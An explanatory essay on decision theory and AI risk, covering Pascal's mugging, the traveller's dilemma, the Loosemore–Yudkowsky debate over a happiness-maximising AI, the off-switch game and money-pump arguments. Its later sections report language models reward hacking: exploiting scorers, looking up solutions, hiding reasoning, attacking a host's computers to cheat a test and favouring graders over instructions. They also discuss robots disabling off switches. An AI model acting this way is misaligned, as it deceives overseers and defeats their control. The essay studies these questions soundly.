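Some philosophers would rather accept the reckless conclusion. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can give to one of two charities. One will certainly use the money to save a person from malaria. The other studies an exotic form of matter that might support infinitely many happy lives in the distant future if the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't. Even if the research has only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, its expected value is greater. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion goes against his own intuition, but he argues that the alternatives are worse, partly for the same reasons as Beckstead and Thomas. For example, a person who rejects the gamble must sometimes let the choice depend on events in ancient Egypt that nobody can now affect.

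He also argues that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results weaken the appeal to intuition, but they don't show which way intuition errs. People who treat 1 in 100 and 1 in a million alike may be taking the smaller risk too seriously.

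Recklessness also has a problem that does not rest on intuitions about tiny probabilities. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A reckless agent would rather give back whatever it wins and play again, because every actual prize is finite. The gamble is therefore better than any of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory leads to a gamble like this, or else implies that one gamble can do at least as well as another in every possible case without being at least as good. They add that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward.

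Wilkinson's position does not commit anyone to paying the mugger. He claims that for any fixed probability, some prize is large enough to justify the gamble, but the mugger's promise becomes less believable as it grows. A reckless agent could also find better uses for the money, since ten livres spent on medical research might have a better chance than 10⁻¹⁶ of leading to an enormous number of happy days.

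Pascal reasons validly, but he loses his wallet because he accepts two premises. The first is that the mugger's honesty does not depend on the size of his promise, which is false. The second is that utility has no limit, but expected utility theory works just as well with a limit. He could keep his wallet by rejecting either premise. The devil's offers are a harder problem because the odds are known and every solution conflicts with some strong intuition. At least one of those intuitions must be wrong, but nobody has shown which.

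### The traveller's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu published the traveller's dilemma in 1994 and later described it for a wider audience in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. Lucy and Pete have bought identical antiques, and their airline has damaged both. The manager, who does not know what the antiques cost, asks each traveller to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100 without consulting the other. If the numbers match, each traveller receives that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower amount, with $2 added for the traveller who wrote it and $2 deducted for the other. For example, if Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, she gets $48 and he gets $44.

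The table gives Lucy's earnings for some of the possible claims.

| | Pete claims 100 | Pete claims 99 | Pete claims 98 | Pete claims 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy claims 100 | $100 | $97 | $96 | $0 |
| Lucy claims 99 | $101 | $99 | $96 | $0 |
| Lucy claims 98 | $100 | $100 | $98 | $0 |
| Lucy claims 2 | $4 | $4 | $4 | $2 |

Suppose both travellers care only about their own money. Claiming 99 is never worse for Lucy than claiming 100, and sometimes better, so she rules out 100. Pete can see this too, and rules out 100 for the same reason. But once neither will claim 100, claiming 98 is never worse than claiming 99 and sometimes better, so both rule out 99. By the same argument, they rule out 98, 97 and every other number down to 3. Both claim 2, and each goes home with $2.

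Game theorists call the result a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. If Pete claims $2, Lucy gets $2 by also claiming $2 and nothing by claiming more. No other pair of claims is a Nash equilibrium.

### What people claimed and what they earned

Few people play this way when the bonus and penalty are small. Monica Capra and three colleagues at the University of Virginia had economics students play for real money, with claims from 80 to 200 cents. With a bonus and penalty of 5 cents, the average claim was 180. Ariel Rubinstein ran an unpaid online version for people who were going to attend his lectures. About 2,500 people chose a number from 180 to 300, with a bonus and penalty of $5. More than half chose 300, and fewer than one in seven chose 180, the equilibrium.

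These players may not have followed the argument, so in 2002 Becker, Carter and Naeve ran the experiment with 51 members of the Game Theory Society, nearly all of them professional game theorists (*Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, 2005). The members played Basu's original version against one another, and the organisers paid one randomly chosen player $20 for every dollar of his or her average result. Of the 45 who chose a single number, only three chose 2, while ten chose 100 and 23 chose a number from 95 to 99. The player who won the draw had averaged $85 a game and received $1,700, whereas a player who claimed 2 could not have averaged more than $4.

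The experts did well because their opponents also claimed high numbers. The deduction assumes that no opponent will, so the experts' success does not show that the deduction is invalid.

People do claim low numbers when the bonus and penalty are large. In the Virginia experiment, the average claim fell to 120 when the bonus and penalty were 80 cents. With repeated play, claims drifted down towards the equilibrium of 80 when the bonus and penalty were large, and up towards 200 when they were small. The deduction gives the same answer whatever their size, so it cannot explain the difference. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca varied the two players' bonuses and penalties separately. They found that changing only a player's own bonus and penalty had the same effect as changing both players' together.

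### How a little doubt changes the answer

*On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma* (Moro, Auday and Tohmé, 2018) lists three assumptions behind the answer 2: the players choose whatever gives them the most utility, their utility depends only on their own money, and their rationality is *common knowledge*. Common knowledge means that each player is rational, each knows the other is, each knows the other knows it, and so on without end. Lucy needs only her own rationality to rule out 100. To rule out 99, she must also know that Pete is rational, and to rule out 98, she must know that he knows she is. Getting down to 2 takes 98 eliminations, and nearly every one requires another layer of knowledge.

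A small doubt is enough to undo this reasoning. Suppose Lucy thinks Pete will probably claim 2 but might, with probability q, claim 100. Her expected value is 2(1 − q) + 4q if she claims 2 and 101q if she claims 99, so claiming 99 is better when q is above 2/99, or about 2%. If the bonus and penalty are $80 instead, Lucy loses $78 by claiming 99 when Pete claims 2, and q must be above about 45% for 99 to be the better claim. So a rational player with ordinary doubts should claim a high number when the penalty is small and may do better with a low one when it is large, which is roughly what people do.

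Moro and colleagues describe several more careful theories of this kind. In one, by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, players minimise their greatest possible regret, the gap between what they earned and what they could have earned against the same claim. A player who claims 2 against someone who claims 100 gets $4 and could have had $101, for a regret of $97. Claims from 96 to 100 never lead to a regret of more than $3. When the players repeat the calculation using only those claims, they choose 97. But if Lucy and Pete each knew that the other would claim 97, each would claim 96, and their claims would start falling again. Halpern and Pass prevent this by assuming that players put little trust in long chains of "she knows that I know".

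Moro and colleagues reply that game theorists playing each other have little reason for such doubts. They suggest that a claim of 2 is irrational because it always leads to a result that both players could improve on. But Lucy chooses only her own claim. If Pete claims 2, she cannot reach any of the better results, and claiming more costs her $2. Moro and colleagues concede that their test rules out every claim from 2 to 97 and that the usual argument rules out the rest, so no claim is left. They then fall back on Basu's suggestion that players should think only in terms of "high" and "low" numbers.

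Basu himself would claim about 95 and expect his opponent to do much the same. He describes this as rationally rejecting rational behaviour, and admits that it is hard to make precise. If ruthless players are expected to claim some number from 90 to 99, then 98 is never worse than 99, so the same reasoning as before rules out 99, then 98, and so on. In a companion piece, *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*, he blames the assumption of common knowledge. He compares it to the assumption in early set theory that a set of everything exists, which seemed obvious until mathematicians traced paradoxes to it.

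The comparison goes too far, because nobody has derived a contradiction from common knowledge in this game. If Lucy knew that Pete would claim 2, then 2 would be her best claim, however silly it looks. But Basu is right that the trouble lies in assuming common knowledge of rationality. The logic is valid, but no two real players have unlimited knowledge of each other's rationality, and even a 2% doubt can make a high claim better. The intuition in favour of a high number is therefore a good guide to playing against real people.

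### When it pays to be irrational

Two players who did have common knowledge of each other's rationality would still get only $2 each instead of $100, and either could gain by becoming less rational. Suppose Pete watches Lucy take a pill that will make her claim 100 whatever happens. He claims 99 and gets $101, and she gets $97 instead of $2. Her claim of 100 is irrational, because she would get $100 by claiming 98, but she was right to take the pill.

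The economist Thomas Schelling discussed such cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a man at the door threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because the householder will then believe he might do it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gives a more elaborate example, called Schelling's answer to armed robbery. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to prove that he is serious. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore asks him to kill them.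 Threats no longer affect the man, so the robber's best option is to run away. The man might hurt someone while insane, but that risk is much smaller.

Parfit uses such cases to distinguish the criticism that people who follow a theory of rationality do badly by its own standard from the criticism that the theory is false. His main target is the self-interest theory, the view that each person should do whatever will make their own life go best. He imagines a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at night. The driver never acts against his own interests and cannot lie convincingly. He promises a passing stranger a large reward for taking him home, but both know that once he is home he will have no reason to pay, so the stranger leaves him there.

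The driver's way of living has defeated his own aims, but Parfit points out that the self-interest theory does not recommend living that way. If people who keep their promises have better lives, the theory implies that the driver should try to become one. So the theory can be true even if it is a bad idea to be someone who always follows it.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. On this view, the driver should keep his promise after he gets home. The armed robbery is an awkward case for Gauthier because, although it was rational to take the drug, it is hard to believe that the insane man is being rational when he asks the robber to kill his children.

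A theory can also be self-defeating for a group that follows it. If Lucy and Pete may claim only 2 or 3, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma. Claiming 2 is better for Lucy whatever she believes about Pete, including whether he is rational, because it earns her $4 instead of $3 if he claims 3, and $2 instead of nothing if he claims 2. Both claim 2 and get $2, when both could have had $3. Parfit argues that this does not refute the self-interest theory either, because that theory is about what each person should do, and each did better than he or she could have by choosing differently. The same result would be a serious objection to a moral theory, which is supposed to tell people how to act together.

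Parfit's distinction does not help with the mugging. If Pascal's odds were right and his utility had no limit, paying would serve his aims better than refusing, so the theory would give him no reason to become someone who refuses. Anyone who thinks he should keep his wallet has to reject one of his premises or the theory itself.

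## The happiness-maximising nanny: would a superintelligence reject an absurd goal?

Pascal calculates correctly and loses his wallet because he never goes back to question his premises. People often assume that a far more intelligent reasoner would recognise an absurd conclusion as a sign that something had gone wrong. The most direct test of this assumption is an AI whose makers tell it to maximise human happiness. It works out that rewiring people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars would be easier than building a world to suit their complicated wishes, so it starts preparing the jars.

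Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described this scenario in 2013. A year earlier, the psychologist Gary Marcus had suggested in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human happiness might put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. Loosemore (2014) gave the machine its nickname in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He argued that it would never be a threat, because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would find a contradiction in this design and rebuild itself to be safe.

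### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

The dispute predates the example of the jars. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and gestures, and whose basic aim would be to produce it. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained on smiling and frowning faces might classify a tiny drawing of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence that aimed at whatever the network counted as a smile might then fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Its programmers might get no warning, because a weaker version could get smiles only by pleasing people.

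Hibbard replied in 2006 that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. Loosemore finds the reply reasonable, and many people would probably agree.

Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard was imagining a ghost in the machine that reads the program and can reinterpret it if the programmer has made a mistake. But an AI has nothing outside its code that could do this. It may be able to tell a drawing from a face, but it acts on the network's score, which is high for both. Even a million training pictures might not rule out the tiny drawings if none of the pictures showed one. If the programmers did exclude them, the AI would fill the galaxy with smiling human faces instead.

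One precaution is to add code that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea but not a complete solution, because an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check with the programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer 2015 version of the paper, Loosemore adds that the story works only because Yudkowsky has put efficiency above every other instruction, and that a designer could easily put it lower.

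They seem to have different code in mind. If the code treats the programmers' satisfaction as a quantity to maximise, rewiring them is one way to raise it. Code that blocks every plan until the programmers approve it would also block the plan to rewire them. Loosemore's design is clearly better, but somebody still has to define approval, and an AI with a strong incentive to get past the check may find a case that the definition doesn't cover, such as approval won by describing the plan accurately but misleadingly.

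Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives a grim example of such a gap. It describes a device that brings about whatever future its user specifies, and avoids futures in which the user presses a regret button. A burning beam falls on the user just as he reaches for the button. Because he never presses it, that future still scores highly.

### Canonical Logical AI and Swarm Relaxation Intelligence

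Loosemore thinks these stories seem plausible only because the people who tell them have one kind of machine in mind, which he calls *Canonical Logical AI*. It stores knowledge as statements made of symbols that each stand for something definite in the world. It gives every statement a degree of truth and derives new statements by fixed rules. Its goals are also written as statements, in a separate module that breaks each goal into smaller steps and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. A mistake in one goal statement can therefore spoil everything the machine does.

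His alternative is *Swarm Relaxation Intelligence*. It consists of many small units, most of which don't stand for anything a person could name. Weak constraints connect the units, which keep adjusting until they satisfy as many constraints as they can. A person reading a smudged word similarly combines several clues, none of which is decisive alone. The shape of the middle letter may suggest "cot", but if the rest of the sentence is about fur and mice, the reader settles on "cat". Goals would work the same way in such a machine, so the idea that people want to live in jars would be weighed against everything else the machine had learned about people.

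Loosemore points out that nobody has ever built a Canonical Logical AI with general human-level ability, whereas about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, namely people, already exist. This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions about how a logical superintelligence would behave. It is a weaker argument that swarm relaxation systems would be safe, because people's goals also emerge from many weak influences, and some people have had terrible goals.

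### The argument from infallibility

The argument that a superintelligent nanny would repair itself has four steps:

1. A superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning can go wrong.
2. The nanny's design makes it act as if its reasoning could not go wrong, even when people show it strong evidence of a mistake.
3. No superintelligent AI could tolerate such a large contradiction between what it knows and how it acts.
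4. Therefore, the nanny would redesign itself to remove the contradiction, and the new design would be safer.

Loosemore calls the assumption behind step 2 the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He imagines the programmers telling the nanny that its reasoning engine can make errors, and that the dopamine plan results from one such error, a design fault that makes it act against their intentions. He says the scenario makes sense only if the nanny answers "I don't care."

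Step 1 leaves little to dispute. Loosemore gives several reasons why the AI would know it is fallible. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, new information can overturn its beliefs, and its probabilities may be wrong. An update to its reasoning software could also have unexpected effects, and limited time forces it to cut some searches short.

The trouble starts at step 2. A surgeon who knows that she sometimes misreads scans still operates when the evidence favours it. Acting on her best estimate does not contradict her knowledge that she makes mistakes. An agent that maximises expected utility can also act on its best estimate while treating every belief as a probability open to revision. Loosemore's contradiction requires a machine that refuses to revise a conclusion when the evidence turns against it.

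### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

The main reply to Loosemore is that the nanny can pursue an absurd goal without rejecting any evidence. If an engineer shows it that the rewiring would cause fatal seizures, it learns that the rewiring would not raise its happiness score and drops the plan. If the engineer instead says that nobody who asked for happiness meant putting people in jars, the nanny can agree that its programmers made a mistake and correctly predict that they will be horrified. But none of this changes its estimate of how high the score will be once everyone is in a jar, and it chooses its actions by that estimate.

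The first correction makes the nanny doubt a belief, but the second would have to make it doubt its goal. Nothing in its design makes it doubt that goal when it learns what the programmers intended, so it can know what people want and still not act on it.

One reader made this point in reply to Loosemore by giving the goal a meaningless name. Suppose the programmers write a definition of benevolence and label it B001. They actually want something else, B002, and the AI works this out. It still has no reason to switch, because a machine that pursues B002 will usually produce less B001. Another reader accused Loosemore of using "benevolence" both for what people mean by the word and for what the code defines. Loosemore dismissed the accusation, but it seems right, because the jar plan is a sensible way to increase B001 even though it is an absurd way to be benevolent.

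In the discussion that followed, Loosemore gave the example of a robot gardener picking strawberries for the kitchen. Its planner concludes that it must use a flamethrower, although the robot knows this would leave only charcoal and can hear the cooks protesting. He argued that a robot that went ahead would be acting as if its planner were always right, and that this was all he meant by the doctrine.

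The flamethrower plan is a failure of instrumental rationality because it would not get the robot any strawberries, so a capable planner would reject it. But the jar plan achieves exactly what the nanny's goal requires. The two plans look alike only to someone who already assumes that the nanny's goal is what its programmers had in mind. If "acting as if infallible" just means pursuing the coded goal whatever the programmers say, then step 2 is true of the nanny, but it does not produce the contradiction that step 3 depends on.

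Loosemore's best support for step 3 is that a nanny that ignores overwhelming evidence about the jars has presumably ignored evidence on other occasions too, and such a machine would never have become superintelligent. This argument is strong against a machine that forms beliefs in a faulty way, such as the gardener, but weaker against the nanny, whose beliefs about jars, brains and programmers are all accurate. A chess program can likewise become extremely strong without evaluating whether its opponent is enjoying the game. Truth maintenance systems also show that a program can keep working despite a real contradiction.

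Step 4 has a further problem. Even if the nanny does redesign itself, it would compare possible designs by the happiness score it expects from each. A version that made fewer reasoning errors would score better, but one that gave people a veto would score worse because they would veto the jars. So the nanny would probably correct its reasoning and keep its goal.

The programmers could try to prevent this by telling the machine to adopt their true intentions once it is clever enough to understand them. But they would have to write this instruction while the machine was still too simple to understand it, so they would need to specify what counts as a true intention. A mistake there could last as long as a mistake about happiness. Loosemore replies that developers would enlist the machine's help in redesigning itself long before it had access to any dopamine. That would be sensible and would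 expose many errors, but it might not reveal a goal that makes the machine behave well while it is weak and badly when it is powerful.

### The orthogonality thesis

The general claim behind these replies is the orthogonality thesis, named in 2012 by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the dialogue about Pascal and the mugger. According to this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like north and east on a map, where you can't work out how far east a town is from how far north it is.

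Expected utility theory makes the thesis plausible, because it takes the utility function as given. If a programmer put a minus sign in front of the nanny's utility function, the same planner would work just as skilfully to make people miserable.

Some philosophers would disagree, because they think that anyone who fully understood a moral truth would be moved to act on it. On this view, a superintelligence that understood why the jars are wrong would stop using them. Loosemore does not rely on this idea. He says his argument assumes nothing about human values and requires only that a machine be logically consistent. But consistency does not rule out monstrous goals, since the madman who wants a nuclear war need not contradict himself.

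He also complains that his opponents have redefined intelligence so that the word fits the nanny. Most people would question the sanity of anyone who proposed the jars, and he thinks the meaning of "intelligent" should reflect that reaction. Perhaps it should, and "clever" would then be a better word for the nanny. But whatever we call it, the nanny is dangerous because it can plan and overcome resistance.

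However, the thesis concerns only which combinations of ability and goal are possible. It doesn't show that developers are likely to build a superintelligence with an absurd goal, which depends on how they build it. A goal written by hand, like the nanny's, can be as far from human wishes as a programmer's mistake allows. A system that learns its goals and its knowledge from the same human data may be much less likely to combine great ability with a ridiculous aim.

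### A robot that is unsure what its goal requires

Designers can build a machine that treats a human protest as a reason to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but which isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan whose value to the person is u. It can carry out the plan at once, which is worth u, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell the person about the plan and wait for them to allow it or switch the robot off.

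Suppose first that the person never makes a mistake. She allows the plan if u is positive and presses the switch if u is negative, so the result is u or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks u might be. Without asking, the robot can do no better than the larger of E[u], from acting, and 0, from switching itself off. The larger of u and 0 is never less than u and never less than 0, and the same must hold for the averages. So

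E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

and the robot never loses by leaving the switch alone. If it thinks that u could be positive or negative, it expects to gain. Being switched off would tell it that the plan was bad, which is useful information for a robot that wants what the person wants.

For example, suppose a better-designed nanny is considering moving an elderly woman from her house to a care home. It estimates an 80% chance that the move would be good for her, with a value of 10, and a 20% chance that it would be bad, with a value of −30. Moving her without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the nanny asks first, she will refuse only if the move would be bad for her, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Asking is better by 6, the average harm that her refusal would prevent.

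Normally, an agent can replace its uncertainty about values with an average and behave exactly the same. A nanny that did this here would treat the move as worth 2 and go ahead. It would overlook the reason to ask the woman, which is that her answer depends on the true value.

People make mistakes, which can change the result. Suppose the woman gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the stakes. The table shows what each choice is worth to a nanny that is 80% sure, 99% sure or certain that the move would be good for her.

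| How sure the nanny is | Acts at once | Asks, and she never errs | Asks, and she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Certain | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The nanny that is 80% sure should still ask, as long as the person it asks errs less than about 43% of the time. For the nanny that is 99% sure, that limit falls to about 3%. A nanny that is certain gains nothing by asking, and any chance of a wrong answer gives it a reason to disable the switch. The nanny in the original story is certain, because it takes its happiness score as given and regards every refusal as a mistake.

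Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. The chance that the person allows a plan of value u is π(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β = 10, the woman would allow the good move about 73% of the time and the bad one about 5% of the time. For the nanny that is 80% sure, asking would then be worth about 5.6, still well above the 2 expected from acting at once. For the nanny that is 99% sure, asking would be worth about 7.2, less than the 9.6 expected from acting at once.

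They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(u) is how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow a plan as the plan gets better, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her decisions closely follow what is good for her. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

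A well-designed robot should therefore sometimes ignore its off switch. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car's job is clear and the passenger has no idea when to stop it. But an overconfident robot may also ignore a sensible adult who tries to switch it off.

Making the robot extremely uncertain is not a good solution, because then it can't tell which plans are worth proposing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the robot less useful, and more so when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which recasts the model in standard game theory, describes the same trade-off between a robot that is too sure to defer and one that defers too often to be much help.

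The robot can be unsure what is good for the woman, but its designers gave it the fixed goal of doing whatever that is. So the game supports Loosemore's claim that people can build a machine that takes objections into account, but not his claim that the nanny would turn itself into one.

The model also covers only one decision, in which the woman's answer is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. A robot that keeps learning will also become more certain and so have less reason to ask, which is harmless if it has learned the right thing.

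### Current models know what users mean and sometimes cheat

Language models are much closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical AI, because nobody writes their goals as statements in a separate module and the numbers they learn in training have no individual meaning. They also interpret many instructions sensibly, as the best models did in Li and colleagues' experiment with everyday questions. If someone asks a current model how to make the residents of a care home happier, it is likely to suggest music and visitors.

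So Hibbard and Loosemore were right that a very capable AI would understand what people mean by happiness. Models also gain this understanding earlier than the replies to Loosemore assumed. By the time developers train a model to follow instructions, it has already learned something about what people want by learning to predict human writing. Developers don't have to define happiness in code, but they still have to choose which answers to reward, and the measures they use are imperfect.

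Reward hacking means scoring well on such a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview published by MIRI, describes early examples. A program in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race, and a simulated claw fooled a human judge by hovering in front of a ball it was supposed to grab. These programs had no concept of what their designers wanted, so they aren't evidence that a machine would understand its instructions and disregard them.

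Later systems do provide such evidence. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were hacking its tests, for example by exploiting the software that scored them. In one experiment, it varied the wording of a prompt and recorded how often reward hacking occurred. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% |
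| Asks for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Asks the model not to cheat | 80% |
| Asks the model not to reward hack | 70% |
| Explains that the work will help Alzheimer's research, and asks for no shortcuts | 70% |

All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests a small number of attempts, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance. But the cheating rate was high in every row, and a plain request not to cheat did not lower it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the systems are aware that cheating goes against users' intentions and do it anyway.

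A smaller test, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, adapted scenarios from METR and another research group and found large differences between models. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often when the instructions forbade it. Claude Opus 4 hacked less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The problem continued in 2026. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one programming test. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on coding problems, and the reviewer judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up 63% of its successful solutions instead of working them out. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on a test. Cheating also occurs in ordinary use. The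 research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken oversight, and classed nearly 2% of them as severe cases.

MIRI has long argued for Yudkowsky's side of this dispute, so its choice of examples may not be neutral. But most of the measurements come from other organisations, including the companies that built the models.

These results do not show that a language model has one fixed goal like the nanny's. Training may have given it a habit of using whatever passes the test, without any general aim. A model may also regard an exploit as legitimate. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, models gave explicit written reasoning for 72% of reward hacking episodes, and the benchmark's author thinks they often present their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. That explanation is more plausible when the task is vague than when the prompt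 rules out cheating.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested o3's aims more directly. They trained versions of the model to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then gave it tasks on which human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency increased over its original training. This evidence comes closest so far to showing a machine that understands a request but pursues the score instead.

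If intelligence led machines to correct their own goals, as Loosemore's argument implies, more capable models should cheat less. The evidence is mixed. According to Rogero's overview, Cursor found that more capable models cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models, and they also cheated more on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. A lower rate of cheating could reflect how developers trained a model as much as its intelligence.

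Those efforts have had some success. Making a test harder to exploit reduces cheating on it, although some models then look for another way around. Penalising a model when its written reasoning mentions a hack can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep hacking. A method called inoculation prompting has worked better. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable, so that a model that does so is following instructions rather than learning to disobey them. Nobody fully understands why this works, and it has known gaps.

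## The money pump: must a capable AI have consistent preferences?

The nanny that puts people in jars calculates the expected utility of each plan and carries out the one with the highest. Many arguments about AI risk rest on the assumption that any sufficiently capable system would choose this way, or at least act as if it did. The usual argument for this assumption is a story about trading called the money pump.

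### Paying to go round in a circle

The coffee drinker from the first section prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. Suppose he has a cup with one lump. A trader offers him a cup with three lumps for his cup and a penny, and he accepts because he prefers three to one. For another penny he swaps the three lumps for two, and for a third penny he swaps the two for one. He is back to one lump and has lost three pennies. His preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the trades.

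Gustafsson gives a version with larger losses. A new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the extra prestige outweighs the $500 cut in pay. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays $1,000 more. The dean charges him $20 each time he switches to a contract he prefers. After three switches, he has his original contract back and has lost $60.

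Someone who foresees the trades can avoid the money pump. If the coffee drinker knows about all three offers, he can predict that accepting the first two would lead him to accept the last. So he pays a penny for the three lumps and then stops, having bought a cup he prefers to his own.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The coffee drinker again starts with one lump, and the trader announces these offers in advance:

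1. Pay a penny, keep your cup, and I will leave.
2. If you refuse, you may swap your cup for one with two lumps.
3. If you refuse that too, you may swap it for one with three lumps.

If the coffee drinker were offered three lumps, he would accept. So when the trader offers two lumps, he is choosing between two and three, and he would take two. At the start, then, he must choose between paying a penny to keep one lump and ending up with two. If having one lump rather than two is worth more than a penny to him, he pays, although he could have kept his cup for nothing by refusing every offer. Gustafsson describes a longer series in which an agent with such preferences pays more than $1,000,000.

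### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Cycles are only one kind of inconsistency. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions, or axioms, for an agent's preferences among prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
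- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third prospect.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when the chance of Z is high enough.

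Sensible people break some of these. A person might prefer $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, yet prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options, so these preferences violate independence. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but would not accept any chance of sudden death to get the extra bar, violates continuity.

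Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function U such that the agent likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y exactly when

Σ P(o in X) × U(o) ≥ Σ P(o in Y) × U(o)

where P(o in X) is the probability of outcome o in X. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, which one can choose freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The converse also holds, so an agent that breaks any of the axioms has no such function. The agent need not calculate anything. It only has to choose as if it did.

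### From the axioms to a prediction about AI

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this kind of reasoning to predict how self-improving AI would behave. An AI consists of code, so it can change itself more easily than a person can. If its preferences let others drain its resources, it has a reason to correct those preferences. Omohundro inferred that it would eventually maximise expected utility.

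In Yudkowsky's version, any process that optimises a system hard enough, including training by its developers, will penalise behaviour that leads to guaranteed losses and so tend to remove it. The AI does not have to rewrite itself. A sufficiently optimised agent would then look to people like an expected utility maximiser, however it worked internally.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) reduces arguments of this type to two premises. The first is that an agent that breaks any of the four axioms is open to a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. The second is that an AI as capable as people will not be open to such trades. If both are true, the theorem implies that the AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. Many writers have then predicted that it would guard its goals, gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off.

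### Whether there are any coherence theorems

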